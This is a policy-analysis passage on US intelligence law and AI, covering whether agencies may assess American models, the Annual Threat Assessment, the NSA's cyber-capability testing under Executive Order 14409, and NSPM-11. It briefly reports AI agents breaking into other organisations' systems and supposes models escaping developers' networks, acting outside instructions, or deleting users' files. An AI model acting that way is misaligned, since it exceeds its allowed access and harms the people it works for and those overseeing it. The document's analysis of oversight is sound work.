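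Agencies must also weigh the risks before they acquire a model. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, War and National Defense* provides for benchmarks of models' safety and other qualities. It also requires standards for secure computing environments where intelligence agencies can test models before acquiring them. Congress therefore expects the agencies to examine commercial models for safety, at least as potential customers.

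Every prompt needs an authorised purpose, even on a public website. If the answer contains information that the agency does not already hold, and an officer copies, saves, supplements or uses it, the agency is presumed to have collected it. Suppose a tester asks Larkspur's model to reroute power on a simulated grid and saves the transcript. Lawyers could treat the transcript as newly collected information about Larkspur, but that would pose little difficulty because the company has agreed to the test. If an answer repeats information that the agency already holds, the agency has normally not collected it again, but the existing limits on keeping and sharing it still apply.

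Under the guidance, an agency modifies a model when it changes the weights, usually through further training, and augments it when it connects extra data or tools without changing the weights. In both cases, the agency must follow its ordinary procedures if it uses information about Americans or other data that those procedures cover. For data obtained under FISA, it must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI.

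Testers sometimes retrain a model to stop refusing requests so they can see what it could do without its safeguards. They could retrain Larkspur's model on invented exercises without having to follow the rules on Americans' data. If they used intercepted hacking traffic that named American victims, those rules would apply, and the rules on searches could apply to every later prompt. The NSA would also need separate approval to share the retrained model with the analyst at Homeland Security.

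### Feldman's objection to the guidance

Feldman accepts the part of the guidance on buying models but argues that the part on modifying them makes little sense. The agencies' procedures are written for information held as separate records that an officer can find, share or delete. Training adjusts a very large number of weights, and each document may affect many of them slightly, so a model does not normally contain a set of records.

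He applies three of the Defense Department's rules to show the difficulty. The five-year limit on unevaluated information about Americans may require an agency to delete one of the millions of documents it used to train a model, but the agency has no reliable way to remove that document's influence short of retraining the model. The rules on sharing could mean that everyone who uses the model needs permission to see all the training documents, even if the model never reveals any of them. The rules on searches assume that a user is looking up a stored record, but a prompt makes the model generate new text.

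Feldman expects cautious agencies to avoid training models in-house. They would instead buy commercial models they cannot inspect properly, or connect a model to a separate database. The database approach fits the old rules better but may work less well. He proposes exempting models that pass privacy tests, and later rewriting the procedures to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it. The guidance calls for a review every six months, but he writes that no revision has been made public.

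The argument is strongest on deletion and weaker on privacy, because models sometimes memorise and repeat passages from their training data. Feldman acknowledges this but says filters, testing and training methods that add random noise can reduce the risk, though not eliminate it. The guidance also applies the rules on searching, keeping and sharing data only "where applicable", so agencies have some room to decide that a rule does not apply. Feldman thinks nervous lawyers will not use that room. He may be right, but he does not identify an agency that has abandoned a project for this reason. His own example of a model adapted for national security, Defense Llama, was trained on material such as military doctrine and international humanitarian law, which is unlikely to contain much private information about Americans.

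Even if Feldman is right about everything, the analyst could still assess Larkspur's model. The agencies would then have another reason to want her assessment, since they would be relying more on commercial models that they did not build and could not fully inspect.

### What the law forbids and what agencies avoid

The analyst can lawfully use all five sources except the private messages, and can use those too if Larkspur provides them. Agencies may still decline to do work that the law allows.

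One reason is that nobody has asked for it. Intelligence managers assign analysts according to priorities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Homeland Security's intelligence office combined the intelligence community's priorities into a single framework and then refined them with state, local and other partners. A danger that none of these people raise is unlikely to get much attention.

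Senior officials are now at least interested in the subject. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that he and many of the president's other national and economic security advisers were discussing the impact of frontier models, The Straits Times reported. In October, Carter (2026) reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither report shows that anyone has asked the agencies about models that act outside their instructions.

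Agencies also worry about appearing to spy on Americans. In 2020 Homeland Security's intelligence office circulated reports on the tweets of two journalists who had published leaked documents about its work. The tweets were public, but the acting secretary ordered the office to stop. GAO found that the office had also failed to carry out two required audits of how it handled Americans' information, one covering its information systems and the other its bulk data. Managers there might reasonably hesitate to open a file on an American company, even if the file contained only published reports.

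A written request from the White House could overcome much of this reluctance, but it could not authorise anyone to intercept Larkspur's messages. If Congress passed S. 4615 in its present form, the analyst's position would become much harder, because her office could no longer collect information that targeted an American company.

### Which steps of the claim the law supports

The law largely supports the first two steps of the claim. Intelligence agencies mainly study foreign threats, although the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office has a wider role. American developers are normally US persons.

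The third step, that analysts therefore do not assess American models, does not follow. The analyst could answer the White House from Larkspur's safety report and from tests the company agreed to, without relying on any foreign link. A CIA analyst would normally need such a link, which intercepted calls about the model could provide.

The rules on US persons also cannot explain the fourth step, that threat reports consequently describe AI as something rivals have, because that step depends on the third. An agency that lawfully assessed Larkspur's model could include its conclusions in a threat report, unless the instructions for that report excluded them.

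## Must the Annual Threat Assessment look only abroad?

The provision that requires the *Annual Threat Assessment*, the intelligence community's public report to Congress, does not contain the word "foreign". It is section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law in December 2020, and is now codified at 50 U.S.C. 3043b. By the first Monday of February each year, the DNI must give the intelligence and armed services committees the community's assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States". The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex to protect intelligence sources and methods. The committees can also ask the DNI to testify about it in public.

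Congress did not list the threats it wanted to hear about, and in ordinary English "worldwide" includes the United States. A narrower meaning can be argued from the requirement that the assessment be one "of the intelligence community". Its subjects should presumably be ones the community works on, and it is unsettled whether national intelligence covers purely domestic threats. But Congress did not write "foreign threats", the phrase that the Senate's pending bill uses to exclude domestic matters.

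ODNI does not treat the word as a limit on where the harm occurs. In 2026 it described the report as an evaluation of threats to "U.S. citizens, the Homeland, and U.S. interests around the world", and titled the first chapter "Homeland". A year earlier it promised warning of "threats of all types", though the foreword began with the "diverse set of foreign actors" who were targeting the country. ODNI has also been flexible about the deadline. The 2023 and 2024 editions are dated the first Monday in February, but the 2026 edition came out on 18 March, more than six weeks late. Nothing in section 617 would prevent a director from adding a chapter on American AI models.

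### AI in the 2026 report

The 2026 edition has a section on AI, about a page long, in a chapter on technological challenges that also covers quantum computing. The chapter's introduction warns that these technologies bring new risks "across the spectrum of domestic and national security interests", and that the risks need serious analysis from the outset. ODNI therefore counted domestic interests as part of the subject before it discussed any foreign country's use of AI.

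ODNI begins the section by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". After a sentence on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio and video, it warns that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". Most of the rest is about competition. ODNI says leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, which other powers' progress is challenging. Both the United States and China make it a priority to be able to design and make advanced chips at home. China is the most capable competitor and wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. It is using a large talent pool, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad.

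ODNI returned to the subject of control at the end of a passage on military and intelligence uses of AI. Armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It could also help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and intelligence analysts can use it to make sense of very large datasets. ODNI added that these applications carry risks, and that "careful human engineering" should reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. That sentence does not mention an adversary. Only those who build or buy a system can engineer it carefully before deployment, and for American systems those are American companies and agencies. The remark is therefore at least as relevant to American systems as to Chinese ones, though ODNI did not say so.

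Neither remark is really an intelligence judgement. Analysts normally estimate what is happening or likely to happen, and say how sure they are. Elsewhere in the report they put al-Qa'ida's membership at "probably" between 15,000 and 28,000. They expect the number of missiles that threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. On control of AI they wrote only what ought to happen. They named no developer or model, gave no probability or date, and described no way people might lose control. A member of the Armed Services Committee could not tell from the text whether the analysts were thinking of a drone that picks the wrong target or of a model that escapes from its developer's computers.

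The passage on China is also vague. It names no Chinese developer or model and has less detail than the equivalent passage a year earlier. That counts against the idea that lawyers removed detail from the section to protect American companies, since the rules on US persons would not normally cover Chinese ones.

AI hardly appears in the rest of the report. The cyber section discusses China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups without mentioning AI, even though the AI section lists cyber operations among the technology's possible uses. The section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI either. It lists bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing as advances that could lead to novel biological threats. The remaining references are brief. The foreword says AI is expected to have a significant effect on national security, the military section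 mentions it alongside drones and commercial imagery, and the overview of China says Beijing wants to depend less on the United States for it.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, went further when she presented the report on 18 March. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that humans must remain in control of "the machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". Her sentence describes the machines themselves as the threat and mentions no foreign power. She also said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, a link the report's cyber section had not made. She gave one example from August 2025, in which attackers used an AI tool to extort data from government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not name the tool or its maker, so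 her listeners could not tell whether it was American.

The written version of Gabbard's statement, from ODNI (2026), has the same warning about machines. It introduces the risks of adopting AI at scale with the clause "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." When she spoke, Gabbard left out that clause and called the risks "serious". In both versions the danger comes from using AI widely, whichever country leads.

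These texts support only limited conclusions. ODNI used information available as of 14 March 2026, so the report could not have included the break-ins by American AI agents later that year. Their absence is not evidence that ODNI would have considered them outside its subject. The report also concentrates on the most direct and serious threats of the coming year, which discourages speculation about future models, though it makes an exception for dangers that early attention might prevent. The National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that prepares the report, offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so the agencies may have studied American models in far more detail than the public version suggests.

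### The AI passages since 2023

Three years earlier, the 2023 edition warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading "faster than companies and governments can shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes", as quoted by SecureWorld, a cybersecurity trade publication. The sentence mentions no country, and it describes companies as part of the effort to keep the technology safe.

The 2024 edition kept the point about speed but changed the risk it described. The American Institute of Physics's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* quotes the new version, in which the pace made it "challenging" for companies and governments to shape norms. According to CDO Magazine, another trade publication, those norms concerned "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics", so the phrase about dangerous outcomes had gone. The magazine's summary also mentions unintended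 consequences, including deepfakes, misinformation and possibly AI-generated viruses or unconventional weapons. The 2024 edition also placed some of the blame on foreign governments. ODNI wrote in the foreword that AI was being exploited in the contest between democratic and authoritarian governments to influence opinion worldwide, and the chapter on China described military research on AI for missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems.

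By 2025, the Annual Threat Assessment discussed AI only under China and Russia. ODNI expected the Chinese military to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and enable attack networks. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors in 2024 to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. Russia was making deepfakes and had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine.

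| Edition | Source of danger in the AI passages | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Technology that spreads faster than companies and governments can manage | No mention in the press account, which quotes only "dangerous outcomes" |
| 2024 | Rapid spread, unintended consequences, and use by authoritarian governments | No mention in the foreword or the press accounts |
| 2025 | China and Russia | Absent |
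| 2026 | Mainly competition from China, but also the autonomy of the machines | Two general remarks |

The 2025 edition fits the claim's fourth step, that official threat reports describe AI mainly as something rivals have. This is probably due in part to how ODNI arranged the threats, "by actor or perpetrator", with drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A model that goes wrong by itself has no perpetrator, so it had no obvious place in the report. In 2026 ODNI arranged the threats by type and region instead, and gave AI its own heading. Section 617, the reporting law, stayed the same throughout, so a change in the law does not explain why ODNI dropped the danger of the technology itself from the 2025 edition and restored it a year later.

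Some topics did not return in the new edition, including the deepfakes and artificial news anchors mentioned the previous year. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) said that the edition "skips disinformation", which is slightly too strong, since the word does appear in a list of Russian methods.

### Domestic harm and dangers without an enemy

A runaway American model would be an unusual subject for the *Annual Threat Assessment* because the danger would come from inside the United States and there might be no enemy. ODNI has experience with each of these situations separately.

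ODNI covers drug overdoses, a domestic harm, because the suppliers are foreign. In 2026 it reported, using figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that fentanyl and other synthetic opioids had caused more than 38,000 deaths in the United States in the year to September 2025, a fall of nearly 30 percent. Under the heading "Foreign Illicit Drug Actors", it traced the supply to Mexican criminal groups and to chemicals from China and India. But once the subject was in the report, the analysts could discuss domestic conditions too. In the 2025 edition, ODNI suggested that an earlier fall in deaths might be due to naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, becoming easier to get in the United States.

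The foreign link can be thin. According to the 2026 report, the most likely terrorist attack in the United States is by a lone offender who already lives there. One of its examples is a 16-year-old from Virginia who wanted to join the Islamic State group. In New Jersey in March 2025, he rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle, then tried to stab the officer. Gabbard told the committee that in 2025 law enforcement had disrupted at least 15 Islamist plotters based in the United States, roughly half of whom had some online contact with Islamist terrorists. The others' only foreign connection may have been propaganda they had read or watched.

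Pandemics and climate change are better precedents for a danger that has no enemy behind it, and so no intentions for spies to discover. The 2023 edition has chapters on climate change and health security alongside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In its foreword, ODNI warned that climate change was exposing more people to extreme weather and food insecurity, and that pathogens were exploiting the changing environment. The first edition under section 617, ODNI's *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), examined the world's threats "against the backdrop of the COVID-19 pandemic".

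It is largely true that these problems are global and that the analysts were mostly interested in their effects abroad, such as migration from poor countries. But American emissions are part of the cause of climate change, so ODNI did not require a danger to come entirely from other countries. The report also covers subjects that most people would not call threats. The 2026 edition includes the strain that retirees put on the public pensions of Italy and Germany.

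A laboratory accident is closer still to a runaway model, because in both cases people lose control of something they are studying or building. In 2025 ODNI reported that the CIA considered a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one. In investigating the origin, the agencies had reviewed old reporting, evaluated new classified and open information, and consulted technical experts. The question had an obvious foreign side, because the possible accident was in China and China refused to cooperate. The 2026 edition warns more generally that advances in biotechnology could raise the potential for "biological safety events" that release pathogens unintentionally. That sentence names no country, although the passage as a whole concerns the programmes of foreign states.

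Each of these examples has some foreign link. A separate ODNI assessment from March 2021, on domestic violent extremism, comes closer to a purely domestic subject. President Biden had asked for it in January, soon after the attack on the Capitol. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center drafted it, with contributions from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the assessment, racially motivated extremists and members of violent militias posed the most lethal domestic threats. These were mainly Americans with domestic motives.

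The intelligence agencies did not need section 617 to produce the 2021 assessment. Domestic terrorism already fell within the missions of the FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office. It is outside the counterterrorism centre's main task, but the centre's statute allows it to receive intelligence on the subject and pass it on. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency have no comparable domestic role, so their contribution presumably concerned connections abroad. The assessment therefore shows that the intelligence agencies can analyse a domestic threat together when the president asks and the agencies with domestic missions do most of the drafting.

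An assessment of American AI models could be organised in the same way, but it would be harder to write. Terrorism is a crime, so FBI investigations give analysts evidence about it. When a model ignores its instructions during a company's internal tests, probably no law has been broken, and the FBI would normally have no file on it. Analysts would have to rely much more on what developers published or agreed to share.

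### Why ODNI has written so little about American models

The law is the weakest explanation. Section 617 does not exclude domestic dangers, ODNI has covered several of them, and the AI passages have changed while the section has not. Legal limits on collection may still have an indirect effect, because agencies that can collect little about American developers have little to report. Section 617 also allows a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods, so a developer that shared test results in confidence might object to seeing them in an unclassified document. ODNI could avoid this problem by describing the danger without the company's data or by briefing the committees in private.

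The evidence for the influence of policymakers' priorities is much better. Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed "the structure of priorities" in the president's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. This was ODNI's choice, since Section 617 does not require the annual report to match the National Security Strategy. The U.S. Code does require the DNI to make a different document, the national intelligence strategy issued every four years, consistent with it.

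The contents pages show the effect of that choice. In 2023, migration and organised crime came on pages 29 and 30, after the chapters on climate and health. The 2025 edition, published under a new administration, begins with drug traffickers and has no chapter on climate, although climate change had continued. The 2026 edition begins with the border, and its foreword cautions readers against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". Such priorities can keep a subject out of the report for years even if no lawyer has objected to it.

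They are less good at explaining why AI, which does get its own section, is covered so thinly. A lack of expertise might explain it, since the section begins with an introductory textbook definition and gives little detail on American or Chinese systems. ODNI said that Gabbard's 2025 testimony drew partly on information from the private sector, and that year's foreword thanked "foreign and external partners and experts". The 2026 foreword mentions only the intelligence community and the wider government. If the analysts did consult fewer outsiders, they would have found it harder to judge models that private companies build. But a change in the acknowledgements is slight evidence, and the work on COVID-19 shows that the agencies can bring in specialists when a question requires them.

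Political risk is another plausible explanation, though even harder to prove. ODNI presents American leadership in AI as a national advantage. A public report that named an American company as a source of danger would be hard to reconcile with that message, and it might make the company less willing to give the government early access to its next model. ODNI's officials have not given this as a reason, and Gabbard's testimony weakens part of this explanation, because she warned at an open hearing about machines that act autonomously against Americans, in stronger language than the report's. Political caution would therefore explain the missing company names better than the missing discussion of the hazard.

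A DNI has publicly confirmed only one of these explanations, the agencies' priorities, which are also the easiest to change. A president could ask for a section on American models, as Biden asked for the assessment of domestic extremism, and Congress could add the subject to section 617. The next edition, due on 1 February 2027, will be the first to cover the months in which American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so ODNI will have to decide whether incidents with an American source and no foreign attacker count as worldwide threats.

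## What AI role were the NSA and the intelligence director given in 2026?

Two presidents have told the NSA to test AI models for hacking ability, and neither limited the tests to foreign models. These instructions are the strongest counterexample to the claim that US intelligence agencies do not assess American AI.

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum, a written instruction to the departments that deal with defence, foreign affairs and intelligence. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models through its AI Security Center. The tests were to measure how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

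Biden put this task in a part of the memorandum about the risks of AI in general, so the NSA was to test models regardless of who made them. ODNI's main tasks were in another part, about protecting American AI from foreign spies. With the National Security Council staff, ODNI had to review the government's intelligence priorities so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign threats to American AI and chip companies. It also had to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt the AI supply chain.

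Other departments were responsible for testing for the remaining hazards. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests on subjects including biological weapons and "system autonomy". The Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Any agency that tested a model for safety had 30 days to share the results with the institute.

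The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, as the law firm Crowell & Moring also notes in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The NSA kept its testing role because Trump had put a new version of it in an executive order three days earlier. Neither June document repeats Biden's instruction to test for system autonomy or his 30-day rule on sharing results.

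### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had rejected an earlier version in May, hours before the signing ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The earlier version provided for 90 days of early government access to new models, while the final order allows 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the first version, called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

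Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the testing scheme. Trump gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to set it up. The Secretary of War was to act through the NSA Director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department.

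Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. It measures "advanced cyber capabilities", presumably skills such as finding unknown flaws in software and using them to break in. The order doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified. One likely reason is that developers could train their models on published tests, which would make the scores meaningless. Realistic tests might also reveal hacking methods that the NSA wants to keep secret.

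The officials also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. That phrase could refer only to setting the threshold, or also to judging whether each model meets it. The second reading fits the order better, because the order names no other official to judge the models.

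The text lets a developer decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The NSA would struggle to score a model that exists only on its developer's servers, but once the company released it, evaluators could test it through an ordinary customer account. Staying out of the program might therefore delay the label but would probably not prevent it.

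Suppose that Larkspur AI, the invented company from the earlier example, decides to take part. It first asks the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If so, Larkspur gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its intellectual property and limit how officials may use the model and what they may disclose. It then releases the model to "other trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. These might be banks or power companies that want to find the flaws in their own software before criminals get a similar tool. Larkspur releases the model to the public later, and the order does not specify how long the partners have access before then.

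Anthropic had already done something similar without an order when it shared a preview of Mythos with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so that they could fix flaws before foreign adversaries and criminals found them.

If the NSA concluded that Larkspur's model was too dangerous to release, section 3 would not give it the power to stop the release. The officials could share their assessment with the company "as appropriate" and try to persuade it to wait. Under the section's last clause, nothing in the section may be read as authorizing a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause applies only to section 3, so it does not affect any powers the government has under other laws.

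The NSA has a smaller role in section 2 of the order. Trump told the Treasury Secretary to consult the agency in setting up a clearinghouse to check newly found software flaws and prioritize the distribution of fixes. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would help voluntarily. Models such as Mythos can find thousands of flaws at a time, more than defenders can fix at once.

### The NSA's two missions

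The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect "national security systems", the government computer systems that handle classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on. Executive Order 12333 lists this job separately from signals intelligence and makes the NSA director the National Manager for these systems. Trump's June memorandum also refers to the director's "National Manager authorities".

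Executive Order 14409 treats model testing as cybersecurity work. It does not mention the Director of National Intelligence or use the terms "foreign intelligence" or "counterintelligence". Its instruction on testing goes to the Secretary of War, who must act through the NSA Director. Trump seems to have chosen the NSA because many of the Defense Department's best computer security specialists work there.

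The order does not specify which of the NSA's missions supports the testing. The agency's protective mission explains much of it, because defending classified networks requires knowing what the newest hacking tools can do. That mission fits less well with the order's aim of helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, whose computers are not national security systems. For that aim, the government could rely on the president's general control over his departments and on the provisions of Executive Order 12333 that let intelligence elements provide technical knowledge to others. The NSA probably needs no more specific authority, because testing a model that a company has voluntarily lent does not intrude on anyone.

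The distinction could matter if Congress passes S. 4615, the Senate bill that would limit "national intelligence" to foreign threats. The bill would probably affect the NSA's tests much less than the work of Homeland Security's intelligence office, because the order does not describe the tests as intelligence.

### Why the tests avoid the limits on collection

A developer that joins the voluntary scheme consents to the tests, and that consent satisfies section 2.3 of Executive Order 12333. The evaluators also do not need a FISA court order, because they do not intercept anything.

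The order's ban on looking into Americans' domestic activities does not prevent the tests, because they examine a product. If evaluators learned that Larkspur's model had found 12 of the 20 flaws they had planted in a program, they would know something about Larkspur's software but almost nothing about its staff. An unreleased model also has few outside users, so evaluators would be unlikely to find Americans' private conversations in its logs.

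The NSA can rely on consent only while the scheme stays voluntary. If the government made access compulsory, the NSA would need a statute, or would have to show that the information belonged to another category that section 2.3 permits, such as foreign intelligence. The clause against mandatory licensing was meant to reassure the industry, but it also preserves consent as the NSA's safest legal basis.

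A company's consent to testing may not cover every use of the results, because Executive Order 14409 expressly provides for restrictions on use and disclosure. If Larkspur allowed testing only for defensive purposes, an NSA analyst who wanted to quote the results in a report on foreign hackers might have to ask the company first.

### What the benchmark does not measure

The benchmark measures what a model can do to other people's computers, but not whether it follows instructions or would misuse that ability.

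A model that is poor at hacking but often deletes its users' files against their wishes would fall below the threshold, and the government would not consider it further under section 3. A model that is excellent at hacking and always follows instructions would be covered. This makes sense if the worry is misuse, since criminals and foreign spies would much prefer the second model. It makes less sense if the worry is that a model will act against its developer's wishes.

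The scores would still be of some use in assessing that hazard. A model that cannot break into computers will have more difficulty escaping its developer's network, and a model with a high score could do more damage if it escaped. AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before the White House completed the scheme in August. The benchmark could have shown that such agents were capable of this, but it was not designed to test whether they would attempt it.

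The order's section on testing also does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Biden's memorandum had divided responsibility for them among the civilian departments and the Pentagon.

### The June directive to defence and intelligence agencies

Three days later, Trump addressed model behaviour in NSPM-11, but only for systems the government itself adopts. Defence and intelligence agencies must make sure these are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor its operation and results and take corrective action. The DNI and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA Director, had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work.

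The NSA and ODNI therefore have to care whether American models follow instructions, at least as customers. Developers often sell much the same model to the public, so a fault the agencies found before buying could matter to many other people. But the public text does not direct the agencies to warn those people, or to test a model the government does not plan to use. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but does not use the term again in its public sections. The agencies may use it in the classified annex, which was due within 90 days.

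Much of the memorandum is about adopting AI quickly. Trump told the agencies to buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and to ensure that no company could switch off or degrade a system that American forces depend on. The agencies must end their contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements" and for sharing information about threats. The NSA could therefore keep testing a company's models after the company's other government work had ended.

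The memorandum also requires the NSA's AI Security Center, the DNI and the Defense and Energy departments to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, improving data-centre security and holding joint "red-team" exercises, in which specialists act as attackers. These exercises could reveal much about American models, although their stated purpose is to stop others from stealing or tampering with them.

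The memorandum supports the claim as it applies to the DNI's own analytic work. Trump told him to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", along with foreign uses of AI and foreign policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. He did not similarly tell the DNI to analyse what American models might do.

| Task assigned in June 2026 | Who does it | Place of American models |
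|---|---|---|
| Judge how well new models can hack | NSA Director, with other officials | Main subject, with early access by consent |
| Set methods for testing AI in national security work | DNI and the Defense Department, through the NSA | Covered when the government wants to use them |
| Guard developers against theft and distillation | NSA, DNI, and the Defense and Energy departments | Something to protect |
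| Collect and analyse AI that threatens the country | DNI and the intelligence elements | Not included |

The last row sets a priority, not a ban, so the DNI may still take up a subject that the president's memorandum leaves out. The memorandum also helps explain why people might believe that the intelligence agencies ignore American AI. Anyone who reads only the instructions to ODNI gets that impression, but the instructions to the NSA suggest the opposite.

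### From order to working scheme

The officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the framework. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said they had finished on time and had begun talks on what to do next.

The government has not published it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argued that the system was voluntary in name only. The order contains no penalty for staying out, so the strength of that argument depends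 on what else the government can do to a company that refuses.

ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the White House told leading developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Yet a warning before release is at least as useful for these models. If hackers misuse a model that runs on its developer's servers, the company can cut them off or add new safeguards, but it can do neither with a copy they have already downloaded. The NSA can test an open model without permission as soon as it is public, but by then hackers can have it too.

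At an event in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". He was talking to several companies about the voluntary scheme, especially those with the most advanced systems. He would not name them, confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, or say whether the early-access arrangement was fully running.

Kosiba wanted models to test, but he also said that rapid improvements were pushing the agency to buy and use the technology more aggressively. Testing may require only a few weeks of access to a model on the company's own servers, while an agency that plans to use a model every day may want it on government computers, perhaps inside a classified network. Kosiba added that people would always "double-, triple-check" what the models produced to keep the agency within the law. This safeguard applies to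 the agency's own use of AI and has little to do with the danger a model poses to others.

In the order, a president openly assigned an intelligence agency to assess American models, with no foreign link required, which disproves the idea that the law keeps such agencies away from those models. Less is known about how much testing the NSA has done under the scheme. By late August, nobody had publicly named a model that the agency had designated or a company that had joined, though the NSA had reportedly been testing Mythos since the spring under some other arrangement.

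### The Super Intelligence Force

Executive Order 14409 left out the DNI, but on 4 October Trump gave him a prominent role in AI policy, announcing on Truth Social that he would head a new Super Intelligence Force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) includes the full post. Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been DNI for two months and had no background in the technology industry.

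Trump had said in September that he would model the force on the Space Force, the military service he created in his first term, but it is a committee. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not mention Vance or Bessent, whom Carter listed as members, in his post.

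The force is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protects Americans' interests. It will handle the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. These duties are not intelligence work, and most of them concern people and companies inside the United States.

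Its first product will be a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of the federal government. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relayed Reuters' reporting, gave a deadline of 120 days. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the same day as the next *Annual Threat Assessment*. Clayton would then be responsible for both documents at once, the first for the White House and the second for Congress.

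The members will also examine how organisations now report breaches and hacks that involve AI, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. This work is close to the problem of AI causing harm without an adversary, because a reported break-in may trace back to an AI agent that no one told to attack.

Trump's announcement gave Clayton no new intelligence powers. A social media post cannot change the National Security Act, and the force's reported assignment relies on existing laws. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* says an executive order of 29 September directed the force's creation. But the purpose and implementation sections of that order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, are about replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Gulf News' *Trump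 unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order also gave a presidential adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

Clayton now has a reason to ask about American AI even when no foreign power is involved, but he would have to be careful about who wrote the report. If ODNI's analysts wrote part of it, their lawyers might have to decide whether "national intelligence" covers dangers with no foreign connection. That question would not come up if staff from the Federal Trade Commission or the personnel office wrote it.

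### Clayton on foreign and domestic risks

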